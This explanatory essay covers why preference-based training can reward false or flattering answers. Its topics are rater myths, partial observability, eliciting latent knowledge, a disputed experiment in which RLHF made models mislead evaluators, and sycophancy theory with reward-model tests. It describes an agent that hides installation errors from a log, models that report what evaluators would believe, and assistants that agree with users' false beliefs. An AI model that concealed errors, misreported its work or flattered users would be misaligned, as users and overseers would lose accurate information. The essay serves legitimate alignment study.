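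The Borda result describes an idealized dataset, and real ones have fewer labels. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) observe in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that usually only one person labels each pair. They prove that if this holds for every pair and the labels put the answers in a consistent order, the fitted scores follow that order. They offer this result as an explanation of why RLHF works well despite the known faults of the Borda count. The scores also follow majorities when several people label each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, which Halpern and colleagues say many developers do.

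In the example with 55 percent informed raters, majority labels would put the true answer first. But they make the problem worse on the original brain question, where 66 percent of picks go to the myth. With enough raters per pair, the majority label nearly always favors the myth, so the dataset looks unanimous and the myth's lead grows as large as the fitting procedure allows. With one rater per pair, the majority label is just that rater's pick, which has a 66 percent chance of being the myth.

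The result also assumes that each answer can have its own score. A real reward model computes all scores from shared parameters, so changing one score changes others. In a survey, Halpern and colleagues recount a proof that a reward model that computes scores as a weighted sum of fixed features can rank two answers opposite to how every rater ranks them. A true answer could therefore score below a false one even if every rater preferred the true one. The proof does not establish how common such cases are.

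### More data and a better fit

Larger datasets and better reward models would shrink only some of these problems. Pukdee and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They drew comparisons from two sets of choice probabilities, one that followed the Bradley–Terry model and one altered so that it didn't. Both sets had the same best-fitting scores. They increased the number of comparisons from 128 to about 131,000.

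With more data, the error in the fitted scores fell by more than half whether or not the model was correct, so the estimates were approaching the best fit. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the model was correct and from 10.2 to 6.6 points when it wasn't. More data reduced the estimation error but not the error from using the wrong kind of model.

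Neither kind of error explains why the myth scores higher than the truth on the brain question. The Bradley–Terry model is correct there, because it can fit any probability for a single pair, and the best fit scores the true answer, "no", 0.66 below the myth. More comparisons make this outcome more certain. The true answer has a 34 percent chance of winning a single comparison. Its chance of winning more than half is 8 percent with ten comparisons and below one in a thousand with a hundred. If 60 percent of raters had been informed, more comparisons would have helped the true answer, raising its chance of winning more than half from 58 percent with one comparison to over 90 percent with a hundred.

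A more flexible model removes the misfit but still learns which answers people prefer. Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which directly predicts which of two answers a person would pick. It can represent cycles, and with unlimited data its predictions don't depend on how often each pair appears. On the brain question it would learn that "no" beats "yes" 34 percent of the time, so an answering model trained to win comparisons would still do best by saying "yes". Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order, so developers can use ordinary classifiers instead of the Bradley–Terry formula. Their theory also defines the right order by the annotators' choices.

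Published accuracy figures for reward models usually measure agreement with evaluators, so they can obscure this. When Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on four public datasets, the models matched the test labels between 74 and 82 percent of the time, and those labels came from another reward model. On the brain question, the most accurate possible predictor of raters' choices always predicts that "yes" will win. It matches the raters' choices 66 percent of the time, even though "yes" is false.

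The developer could perhaps also model the raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a common method that gives each annotator a reliability parameter, which is higher the more closely her choices match the shared scores. This helps if the less informed raters make scattered mistakes. But if most raters believe the same myth, answers that repeat it get higher shared scores, and the method would rate the informed minority as unreliable.

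Siththaranjan and colleagues instead fit a range of possible scores to each answer, with a wider range when raters seem to disagree. They tested this on data collected under two different instructions, to prefer helpful answers or to prefer harmless ones. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25 percent of the prompts in a set designed to trick chatbots. Judging each answer by the low end of its range reduced this to 13 percent. Avoiding answers that some raters strongly oppose makes sense for harmful requests, but raters may also disagree about a true answer that contradicts a common belief, so the same caution could make the model evasive on factual questions.

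Comparisons alone can't show which group of raters is right. Suppose the correct answer to one question is "no" and 30 percent of raters know it, while the correct answer to another is "yes" and 70 percent know it. The remaining raters believe the wrong answer. If raters follow their beliefs 90 percent of the time, "no" wins 34 percent of comparisons in both cases, so any method that uses only the comparisons must score the two answers the same way for both questions. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a related limit for preferences, that even unlimited comparisons can't always determine which answer raters value more on average. To tell the two questions apart, a developer needs information from outside the comparisons, such as an answer key or a record of which raters had checked the facts.

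## When the rater cannot tell which answer is true

A developer who worries about popular myths can look for raters who know they are false. But for some questions no rater knows the answer, because the model has information that the raters don't. A model with a search tool may read a web page that the rater never sees, and a model that writes software may run programs whose output the rater never opens.

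Suppose a user again asks whether a museum opens on Mondays, but this time the answering model reads the museum's website before it answers. The rater sees the question and two answers, "It's open on Mondays" and "It's closed on Mondays", but not the website.

### Two situations that look the same

The museum may be open or closed on Mondays. If the rater sees the same thing in both cases, whatever the model answers, and the reward depends only on the prompt, the answer and what the rater sees, then each answer earns the same reward in both cases. If "open" earns more than "closed", it does so even when the museum is closed. Like any reward that doesn't depend on the fact, this one can't be incentive-compatible.

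The argument applies only if the two situations look the same to the rater whatever the model answers. If the true answer comes with a link that she can open, the situations no longer look the same. The argument also doesn't apply if she learns the answer some other way before the developer computes the reward. A quotation from the website doesn't help if she can't check it, because the model can write the same quotation whether or not it is genuine.

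The argument holds even if the rater is careful. Suppose she knows that 80 percent of museums close on Mondays, so she picks "closed" 80 percent of the time. The fitted reward then scores "closed" higher than "open" by log(80/20), or 1.39, for every museum. On 100 typical questions, a model that always says "closed" gets this extra reward 100 times. A model that reads each museum's website and reports what it finds gets it only 80 times, so using its knowledge lowers its reward.

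If the rater has no idea which answer is true and picks at random, true and false answers earn the same reward on average. A small advantage in tone or length is then enough to decide which answer training favours.

### What training favours when raters see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study a more general case, in which an AI system carries out a task in several steps and the rater sees only some of what happens. Let s be everything that happened, G(s) its true value to the rater, and O(s) what she sees. She can't be sure what happened, so she holds a belief B(s′ | O(s)), which is the probability she gives to each course of events s′ after seeing O(s). The paper assumes that her choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, except that she compares expected values under this belief. With unlimited comparisons, the usual fitting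 procedure then recovers, up to a constant,

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

This is how good the events look to her. It depends on s only through O(s), so events that look alike get the same score. Training on this reward looks for the policy π (a rule for what to do in each situation) with the highest average,

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\,[G_{\text{obs}}(s)]$$

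when what the rater cares about is J(π), the average of the true value G(s). Lang and colleagues note that the same holds for direct preference optimization.

The rater can be wrong in two ways. The overestimation error of s is the amount by which G_obs(s) exceeds G(s), or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which G_obs(s) falls short of G(s), or zero if it doesn't. Averaging these errors over what a policy π does gives Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π).

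A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs, so the rater overrates it more and it looks better to her. A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error and a lower J, so it corrects the rater's doubts but gives up something she values more. The paper's example is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, when fifteen minutes would have been enough, and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. Neither definition requires an intention to mislead.

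The central theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. It compares a policy that is best by J but not by J_obs with one that is best by J_obs but not by J. Relative to the truly best policy, the one that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof takes only a few lines. At most one of the two errors can be nonzero for any s, so their difference equals G_obs(s) − G(s). Taking averages gives

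$$\bar{E}^{+}(\pi) - \bar{E}^{-}(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

Moving from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises J_obs and lowers J, so the difference J_obs − J increases. This can happen only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls.

The theorem doesn't show that the two policies differ on a given task, or how much is lost when they do. For a factual question, we can give a true answer the value 1 and a false one 0. G_obs is then the probability that the rater assigns to the answer being true, and overestimation is the probability she assigns to a false answer being true.

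### An agent that hides its errors

In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them, and the rater sees only a log. Once the drivers are in place, the agent can stop, try to install CUDA normally, or try to install it with error messages suppressed. The agent earns 1 point for the drivers and 10 more for a working copy of CUDA. It loses 5 points for a failed attempt, or 5 + r if it hid the errors, where r is a penalty for concealment.

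A successful installation appears in the log whether or not errors are hidden. A hidden failure produces the same short log as stopping early, which has one line confirming the drivers. Let h be the probability that the rater assigns to a hidden failure when she sees this log. Take r = 1, h = 0.5 and an even chance that the installation works. Stopping early is then worth 1 and a hidden failure −5, so the rater values the short log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. She values a visible failure at −4. Hiding a failure therefore raises her estimate by 2 points, even though it lowers the true value by 1.

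| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True value | Value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries to install CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on the rater's choices therefore favours hiding errors. Hiding them is deceptive inflation because it raises the average overestimation error from 0 in the open attempt to 1.5.

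A more suspicious rater would prevent it, because once h is above 5/(5 + r), which is 5/6 here, the open attempt scores higher than the hidden one. But suspicion can also do harm. Suppose the installation has only a 10 percent chance of working, so that stopping is the best choice, and let h = 0.9. The short log now looks worth −4.4, because the rater mistakes an agent that sensibly stopped for one that hid a failure. Stopping is actually worth 1. An open attempt is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly, so training favours an attempt that will probably fail over stopping. This is called overjustification. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one third, stopping is the best choice, but no level of suspicion makes it score best.

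Lang and colleagues also simulated the example. They fitted a reward to the choices of an artificial rater, computed the policy that maximized that reward, and found that the agent switched from hiding errors to logging openly exactly where the formula predicts. The simulation checks the calculation but isn't evidence about how trained language models behave.

Another example in the paper shows that raters cannot avoid the problem by choosing by some rule other than comparing expected values. Three actions normally lead to outcomes A, B and C. C is the best outcome, but the action that aims for it occasionally produces A instead. B and C look identical to the rater. If she prefers their shared appearance to that of A, training picks the action that leads to B, because it always produces that appearance. If she prefers A, training picks the action that leads to A. No rule for choosing between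 the two appearances makes aiming for C the single best action.

A rater could avoid this problem if she knew exactly how the policy behaves in every situation and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge. J_obs would then equal J, even if she saw nothing. In the museum example, she would trust every answer from a model she knew to be truthful, and expect 80 percent accuracy from one she knew always said "closed". But the value she gave "closed" would then depend on which model wrote it, whereas a reward model gives the same text the same score. Lang and colleagues call such a rater unrealistic.

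### Whether a reward model can know more than its raters

The argument assumed that the reward depends only on the prompt, the answer and what the rater sees. A reward model can break this assumption because it is itself a language model and may have learned facts from its training text that the raters don't know. The developer may also show it the website that the raters didn't see. Raters mostly pick the true answer when they can check it, so a reward model fitted to their picks could learn to score answers by whether they are true, and do the same on questions the raters can't check. "Open" would then score higher than "closed" when the museum is open, and lower when it isn't.

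The reward model can use a fact only if it appears in the training text or the model's input. If the museum changed its hours last week and neither includes the change, the reward model has no more information about the hours than the rater does, and the original argument still holds.

Lang and colleagues explore one way to use a reward model that sees more than the rater does. If the developer knew what the rater believes on seeing each log, he could look for the true values that would explain her choices, instead of assuming that things are as good as they look to her. They tried this in four simulated cases where the usual method had failed. It found the best policy in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the developer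 can infer only an average of the two outcomes' values from the rater's choices. A reward that gives a very high score to success with errors suppressed can therefore fit her choices perfectly. The method also needs an accurate description of the rater's beliefs, which developers seldom have.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why generalization towards the truth is not guaranteed. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond and includes a model that predicts what a security camera will show. The developer trains a second component, the "reporter", to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on its pedestal?" For training data, people label scenarios simple enough that they are confident of the answer. The developer wants to use the reporter on harder cases, in which a thief may have tampered with the camera so that the video looks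 normal.

Two different reporters would pass this training. The "direct translator" reports what the prediction model has inferred about the diamond. The "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from watching the video. They give the same answers wherever people are right, so they have the same loss and the training data can't favour either. On the tampered video, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

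A reward model could score an answer by whether it is true or by whether a rater would believe it. When raters make predictable mistakes, the second kind fits their preferences better. Suppose raters always pick the true answer on 90 percent of questions and always pick the false one on the other 10 percent, and each reward model scores its preferred answer 2 points above the other. The average loss is then 0.33 for the model that tracks the truth and 0.13 for the one that tracks the raters' beliefs.

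Christiano and colleagues don't claim that training will produce the human simulator. They find it plausible at first sight that a reporter would generalize honestly, since the prediction model already represents what is happening and the reporter only has to put that into words. They reject any training strategy for which they can describe a believable failure, so their counterexample shows that the strategy could fail but not how often it would.

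Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalize this worry as theorems. They use causal diagrams, in which arrows show which facts influence the evaluator's verdict and which facts the answering model can observe. An answer is honest if it is the one the model considers most likely. The training reward is 1 if the answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. The theorems concern "robustly capable" models, which choose the answers with the highest expected reward however the circumstances change.

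One theorem covers evaluators who make learnable mistakes during training, meaning cases where the model's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. For example, a model may have read that a museum is open but expect the rater to think it is closed. Under some technical conditions, including that the answer affects nothing except the reward, every robustly capable model trained with such an evaluator is dishonest and reports what the evaluator would believe. Mistakes that the model can't predict needn't have this effect. If a rater errs at random one time in ten, the true answer is still the one most likely to match her verdict.

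The impossibility theorem in the title concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances. A training strategy is "indifferent" between robustly capable models if, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. Such a strategy may produce a model that reports what the evaluator would believe instead of an honest one.

The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that training does not favour honest reporting over other strategies that earn the same feedback. Someone who expects models to generalize towards the truth would reject this assumption, perhaps because they think honest reporting is simpler to learn. The theorem is compatible with that view, since it shows only that perfect feedback on a model's answers can't guarantee honesty without some further reason why training would favour it. The theorem applies only to training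 that depends on behaviour, so it doesn't cover methods that examine a model's internal workings. Some of its other assumptions are generous, for instance that the developers and the model describe the world with the same variables, and that the evaluator understands correctly how the world works.

The theorem about learnable mistakes matters more for ordinary preference data. Raters who can't see the website will be wrong about some museums in ways that a capable model can predict. If a reward model replaces the evaluator, the theorem applies to whatever mistakes the reward model has learned from the raters. A developer who relies on the reward model to be more accurate than its raters therefore needs it not to copy their predictable errors, even though copying them would fit the data better.

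### A disputed experiment

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training of this kind makes real language models more misleading. The researchers used two tasks with known right answers. In QuALITY, the model reads a long passage, picks one of two answers to a question about it, and argues for its choice. In APPS, it writes a program to solve a coding problem. For QuALITY, they trained one model with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of answers to such questions, and another with a general reward model fitted to comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

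People then judged 250 outputs from before training and 250 from after it, without knowing which were which. On QuALITY, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to check each answer against the passage. On APPS, 10 students of computing or electronics had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

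| Task and training reward | Change in approval | People's error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

The models' actual correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. On QuALITY, false positives rose by 24.1 percentage points under the task-specific reward, which the paper's headline figure gives as 24.1 percent. With that reward, people were wrong more than half the time.

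Wen and colleagues also report that people became more confident in their wrong judgements, but they warn that the stated confidence isn't a true probability. On APPS, a judge earned 9 dollars for being right with full confidence, 1 dollar for being wrong with full confidence, and 2 dollars for being unsure. Even a judge who was only 50 percent sure would expect 5 dollars from claiming full confidence, so the payment rewarded overstated confidence, as the linear rule for forecasts does. This affects the false-positive rate less, because that rate depends only on whether confidence was above 50 percent.

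Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs may explain much of this. The training code cut each passage off after 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the passages average about 5,000, so the answering model usually had to guess. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the answering model's answer with its argument, and none of the passage. When they repeated the training with the general reward, the reward rose while accuracy fell somewhat, as in the original. But the trained model had also learned to pick the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

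They then fixed the set-up for this reward. They switched to a model that could read longer texts, gave the whole passage to both the answering model and the reward model, and prompted the answering model to reason before it answered. Accuracy rose substantially along with the reward. To see how much the passage mattered, they repeated the training with the new model and prompt but, as in the original set-up, cut the passage short for the answering model and withheld it from the reward model. Accuracy was much lower than with the full passage, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore can't be the only cause of the original decline. The new model or the reasoning prompt must also have helped, but they didn't test these two separately.

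Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the human study, so their results don't show whether people would find the repaired model's wrong answers more convincing. They also didn't re-run the task-specific reward, which produced the 24.1-point rise, although that reward model lacked the passage too. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute whether this experiment shows models doing so under ordinary training.

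Wen and colleagues replied that popular training software also cuts texts short, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long ones. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article. That is a fair imitation of an uninformed rater, since a reward model that never sees the passage gives an argument the same score whatever the passage says. But they had presented the set-up as standard practice without mentioning that they had withheld the passage, and the raters in their human study had the passage.

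Cutting the passage short for the answering model is harder to defend if the experiment is meant to study honesty, because a model that hasn't read the relevant part of a story has no knowledge of it to hide. In the museum argument, the answering model has seen the evidence and the evaluator hasn't. The repaired runs don't test that case either, because they gave the full passage to both models or to neither.

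The programming result is less affected by the dispute. There the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise, so a correct program and one that failed only on harder cases got the same reward. The researchers chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The rule wasn't fitted to comparisons, but it had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgements, close to the 0.63 between one person and another. The full set of tests had a correlation of only 0.49. Chandna and colleagues found that about 30 percent of the problem descriptions were too long for the training code, which cut off their endings. They didn't retrain the model, but said they would be somewhat surprised if such faults accounted for most of the effect. After training, the model's incorrect programs were harder to read and contained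 fewer of the common errors that people look for, and some passed every test that the judges wrote.

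## When raters reward agreement with a false belief

A rater who can't check an answer usually still has an opinion about the question, and the model can often predict it. Sometimes the user states the opinion, as in "I think we only use a tenth of our brains. Is that right?" Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with such a belief even though it is false. Long before chatbots, economists found that employees and newspapers have the same incentive to agree.

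### Yes men and slanted news

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studied firms in which supervisors judge workers subjectively. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* explains the model. A supervisor needs to know some number. A worker can investigate it, and the harder he works, the more accurate his estimate. The supervisor has her own, rougher estimate. She wants him to work hard, but nobody will ever learn the true number, so she can only compare his report with her estimate and pay him more the closer they are.

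This works as long as he knows nothing about her estimate. If her errors are as likely to be too high as too low, his best guess at her figure is also his best guess at the truth, so he does well to investigate and report what he finds. It stops working when he can find out her estimate. Suppose a museum needs a forecast of next year's visitors. His research points to 100,000, and he hears that her figure is 140,000. Her figure is some evidence too, and if her errors are typically twice as large as his and unrelated to them, the best estimate from both figures is 108,000, but he earns the highest reward by reporting 140,000.

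Prendergast argues that the firm itself creates this incentive, because it needs a way to make workers exert effort. A firm may even do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. Overcoming Bias objects that a supervisor in this model should hide her opinion until the worker has reported, whereas real supervisors of yes men usually make their opinions clear. Chatbot users often do the same by stating their opinion in the question.

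In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) describe a related problem for news outlets. Readers don't know how good a newspaper is, so they judge it partly by whether its reports fit what they already believe. A newspaper that wants a reputation for quality therefore slants its reports towards those beliefs, even though this can leave everyone worse off.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose readers think a newspaper is equally likely to be good, meaning it always prints the truth, or bad, meaning it prints "yes" or "no" at random. They are also 80 percent sure that the answer to some question is "yes". By Bayes' rule, printing "yes" raises their probability that the newspaper is good from 50 to 62 percent, while printing "no" lowers it to 29 percent. A good newspaper therefore damages its reputation when it truthfully prints "no".

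If readers later learn the answer, they will give a newspaper that was right a 67 percent chance of being good, and one that was wrong no chance. Printing the truth therefore gives the better expected reputation when the chance of later discovery is above about one third. Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less slant when the audience has independent evidence, and they present data consistent with this. They also predict that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce slant. Marginal Revolution's *Jesse Shapiro on media bias* (2006) also reports their prediction that bias will be greater in stories whose outcomes take time to emerge.

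Raters typically choose between answers soon after reading them, when they have had little chance to discover that their own beliefs were mistaken. They can also prefer agreement without being vain, since a rater who is fairly sure of something has good reason to think that an answer contradicting it is wrong.

### What raters chose when the user was wrong

Early evidence that this happens with language models came from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested five assistants released by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When users suggested a wrong answer but said they were really not sure, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent. When users questioned a correct answer, one of the assistants, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

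To test whether preference data could be a cause, they took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons collected by Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then used these features to predict which answer the raters preferred. It was correct on about 71 percent of new pairs, nearly as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

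Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer raters preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that chance, so the raters seem to have rewarded both. Because GPT-4 labeled which answers were more truthful, the regression can separate the two effects only to the extent that those labels were accurate.

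In a second, more direct experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They prepared three kinds of reply to each: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a convincing agreement. To imitate a highly capable flatterer, they generated 4,096 agreeing replies and kept the one that an earlier reward model scored highest.

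The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction for 95 percent of the misconceptions. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions, those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, the agreeing reply scored higher 45 percent of the time. Explaining a correction therefore makes it much more likely to outscore agreement, and also gives the evaluator something to check.

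Five crowdworkers then compared each agreeing reply with the explained correction. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't look anything up, and none of them was the user who held the belief. The experiment therefore measures how well outsiders can tell a good argument for the truth from a good argument for an error, not how users would rate a correction of their own mistake.

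Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy, so a reward that sometimes favours agreement can evidently make a model either more or less sycophantic. Best-of-N selection reduced two kinds of sycophancy, giving a wrong answer the user had suggested and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But more sycophancy remained than when the researchers added an explicit request for truthful answers to the conversation the same reward model scored. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, both repeating the user's mistake and praising a text because the user liked it became more common.

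### What determines the direction

Shapira and colleagues work out when optimization makes sycophancy more common. Take a prompt that conveys a false belief. Let A(y) be 1 if the answer y endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. As before, training with optimization pressure β weights each of the starting model's answers exponentially by its score r. Their first theorem gives the resulting change in the share of agreeing answers:

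$$\Pr_{\beta}(A=1)-\Pr_{\text{start}}(A=1)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{start}}\big(A,\;e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]$$

The covariance measures how much A and the weight rise and fall together across the starting model's answers. It is positive if agreeing answers get more than the average weight. The proof starts from the share of agreeing answers after training, which is the starting average of the product of A and the weight, divided by the average weight Z. Subtracting the starting average of A leaves the covariance divided by Z.

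Because A is either 0 or 1, the change can also be written as

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

where p is the share of agreeing answers before training, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. Sycophancy increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

Suppose the user says he believes the brain myth, and this alone lowers the starting model's rate of true answers to 80 percent. With the raters from the earlier example, 30 percent of whom knew the fact, the true answer scores 0.66 lower than the myth. If we set the true answer's score to zero, then at β = 1 its weight is 1 and the myth's is 1.93, so Z is 1.19. The share of answers that repeat the myth rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.93 / 1.19, or 13 percentage points, and the share of true answers falls to 67 percent.

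| Optimization pressure β | True answers | Answers repeating the myth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 52% | 48% |
| 5 | 13% | 87% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 99.5% |

The raters' opinions are the same in every row. Training compounds the myth's small lead, a 66 percent preference, until almost no answers are true.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model gives the two answers equally often and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same one. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification effectively disappears if the starting model is confident in what it knows regardless of what the user thinks. This holds under moderate pressure but not under strong pressure. A model that starts with 99.9 percent true answers would repeat the myth only 0.2 percent of the time at β = 1 and 2.6 percent at β = 5, but 42 percent at β = 10. It takes more pressure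 to corrupt the answers of a confident model, but the model is immune only if it never gives the false answer at the start.

For best-of-N selection, a similar theorem replaces the exponential weight with a power of the answer's rank among the starting model's answers. In the brain example, the developer returns the myth whenever it appears among the N samples, which happens 59 percent of the time with four samples and 97 percent with sixteen. Only the order of the scores matters, so these figures would be the same if the myth led by 0.01 instead of 0.66.

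When the pressure is weak (β is small), the exponential weight is close to 1 + βr, so the change in sycophancy is roughly β times the covariance between agreement and the score itself. Sycophancy then increases if agreeing answers have a higher average score than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between these averages the mean reward gap.

When training optimizes the reward more strongly (higher β), a few very high-scoring answers can matter more than the average. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine out of ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, an unusually eloquent one, scores 5. Agreeing answers average 0.5. If they make up 20 percent of answers at the start, training at β = 0.1 lowers their share slightly, to 19 percent. Above about β = 0.3, training raises their share, and at β = 1 it reaches 59 percent. A developer who measured average scores,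 or tested only light training, would wrongly conclude that the reward discourages sycophancy.

### When most raters prefer agreement

The scores come from raters' choices, so Shapira and colleagues next ask which choices produce a positive mean gap. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer y₁ and a correcting answer y₀ can create a difference between the two groups. For these mixed pairs, they define the bias statistic

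$$B=\mathbb{E}_{y_1}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0)}{1-P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0)}\right]$$

which is the average log-odds that raters pick the agreeing answer. When the Bradley–Terry model matches the choice probabilities, each of these log-odds equals a gap between two scores, so B equals the mean reward gap. The brain example has only one mixed pair, and B is 0.66.

If the model doesn't match the choices, B and the gap can have opposite signs. In the paper's constructed example with four answers, B is 0.32 and the mean gap is −0.07. But a large enough B guarantees a positive gap. If all the real and predicted probabilities for mixed pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the predictions are off by ε on average, the gap is at least B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)). For example, with probabilities between 10 and 90 percent and an average error of 2 percentage points, the gap is positive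 for any B above 0.22.

Agreeing answers can get a lower average score than corrections even if raters usually prefer them and the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers beat any correction 60 percent of the time, while the tenth is crude flattery and wins only 1 percent of the time. Raters then pick agreement in 54 percent of mixed pairs. But the log-odds of winning, which are the score differences in this model, are 0.41 for the nine better answers and −4.60 for the crude one. The crude answer's large deficit outweighs the others' small leads, so agreeing answers score 0.09 lower than corrections on average.

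This exception matters only under weak pressure. In the example, sycophancy falls slightly at first but rises above a β of about 0.1, because training has made the crude flattery rare and the remaining agreeing answers score higher than the corrections. If all corrections have the same score, a majority preference for agreement always increases sycophancy once β reaches 1. At β = 1, an agreeing answer's weight relative to a correction equals its odds of beating that correction, and the average of these odds is at least the odds for the average win rate.

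### A test with open reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models favour agreement. They used prompts from the sycophancy tests by Sharma and colleagues, in which a user tentatively suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. They generated 128 answers to each prompt. For 64 of them, they instructed the model to support the user's stance without admitting that the stance could be wrong, and for the other 64 to put factual accuracy first and correct the user. They then scored all the answers with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

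Answers that agreed with the user's false belief had a higher average score than corrections on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. The share was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer, and similar for reward models with 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The reward favoured the correction on most prompts, which fits the finding that crowdworkers tend to prefer corrections that include an explanation.

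The two sets of answers came from different instructions, so they may differ in tone as well as in agreement. The researchers acknowledge that a reward model might score answers higher for their more encouraging style rather than for their agreement, and that they didn't control for length or sentiment. Some of the prompts also contain no factual error in the ordinary sense. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks the model for its favourite colour and suggests that it is blue. The reward models were also much smaller than those developers often use for commercial chatbots.

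The researchers next tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimization. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap, had a different model answer them without any instruction to agree or correct, and used the reward model to select the best of N answers. As N grew, the share of sycophantic answers rose on prompts where agreement had scored higher on average and fell on the rest, so selection made the answers to those remaining prompts more truthful. This may also explain the mixed results of the Claude 2 experiments, since the overall effect depends on the balance between the two kinds of prompt.

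The same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers, so some agreement between the two was expected. Still, the test does show that a gap measured on staged answers carries over to the answers a model gives unprompted. The researchers also compared the model with a version trained further by reinforcement learning. The further-trained version was more sycophantic over the whole set of prompts, but this comparison covers only one pair of models.

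### A penalty for agreement

If the reward favours agreement, a developer can subtract something from the score of agreeing answers. Shapira and colleagues look for the smallest change that works. Among all the ways of answering a prompt that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, they take the one closest, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to what ordinary training would have produced. Exactly one exists, and the developer can reach it by training on the corrected reward

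$$r_{\text{corr}}(y)=r(y)-\lambda A(y),\qquad \lambda=\max\left\{0,\;\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

for prompts that convey a false belief, and on the ordinary reward for all others. In the brain example λ is 0.66 at any pressure. This cancels the myth's lead, and the model goes on giving the true answer 80 percent of the time. In the example with the eloquent agreeing answers, λ is zero at β = 0.1 and 1.76 at β = 1, so the right penalty can depend on how hard the developer trains.

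The correction only stops sycophancy from increasing. The developer would need a larger penalty to get above 80 percent true answers. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so the paper derives a version with one λ for all false-belief prompts. This version prevents an increase on average, though sycophancy could still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

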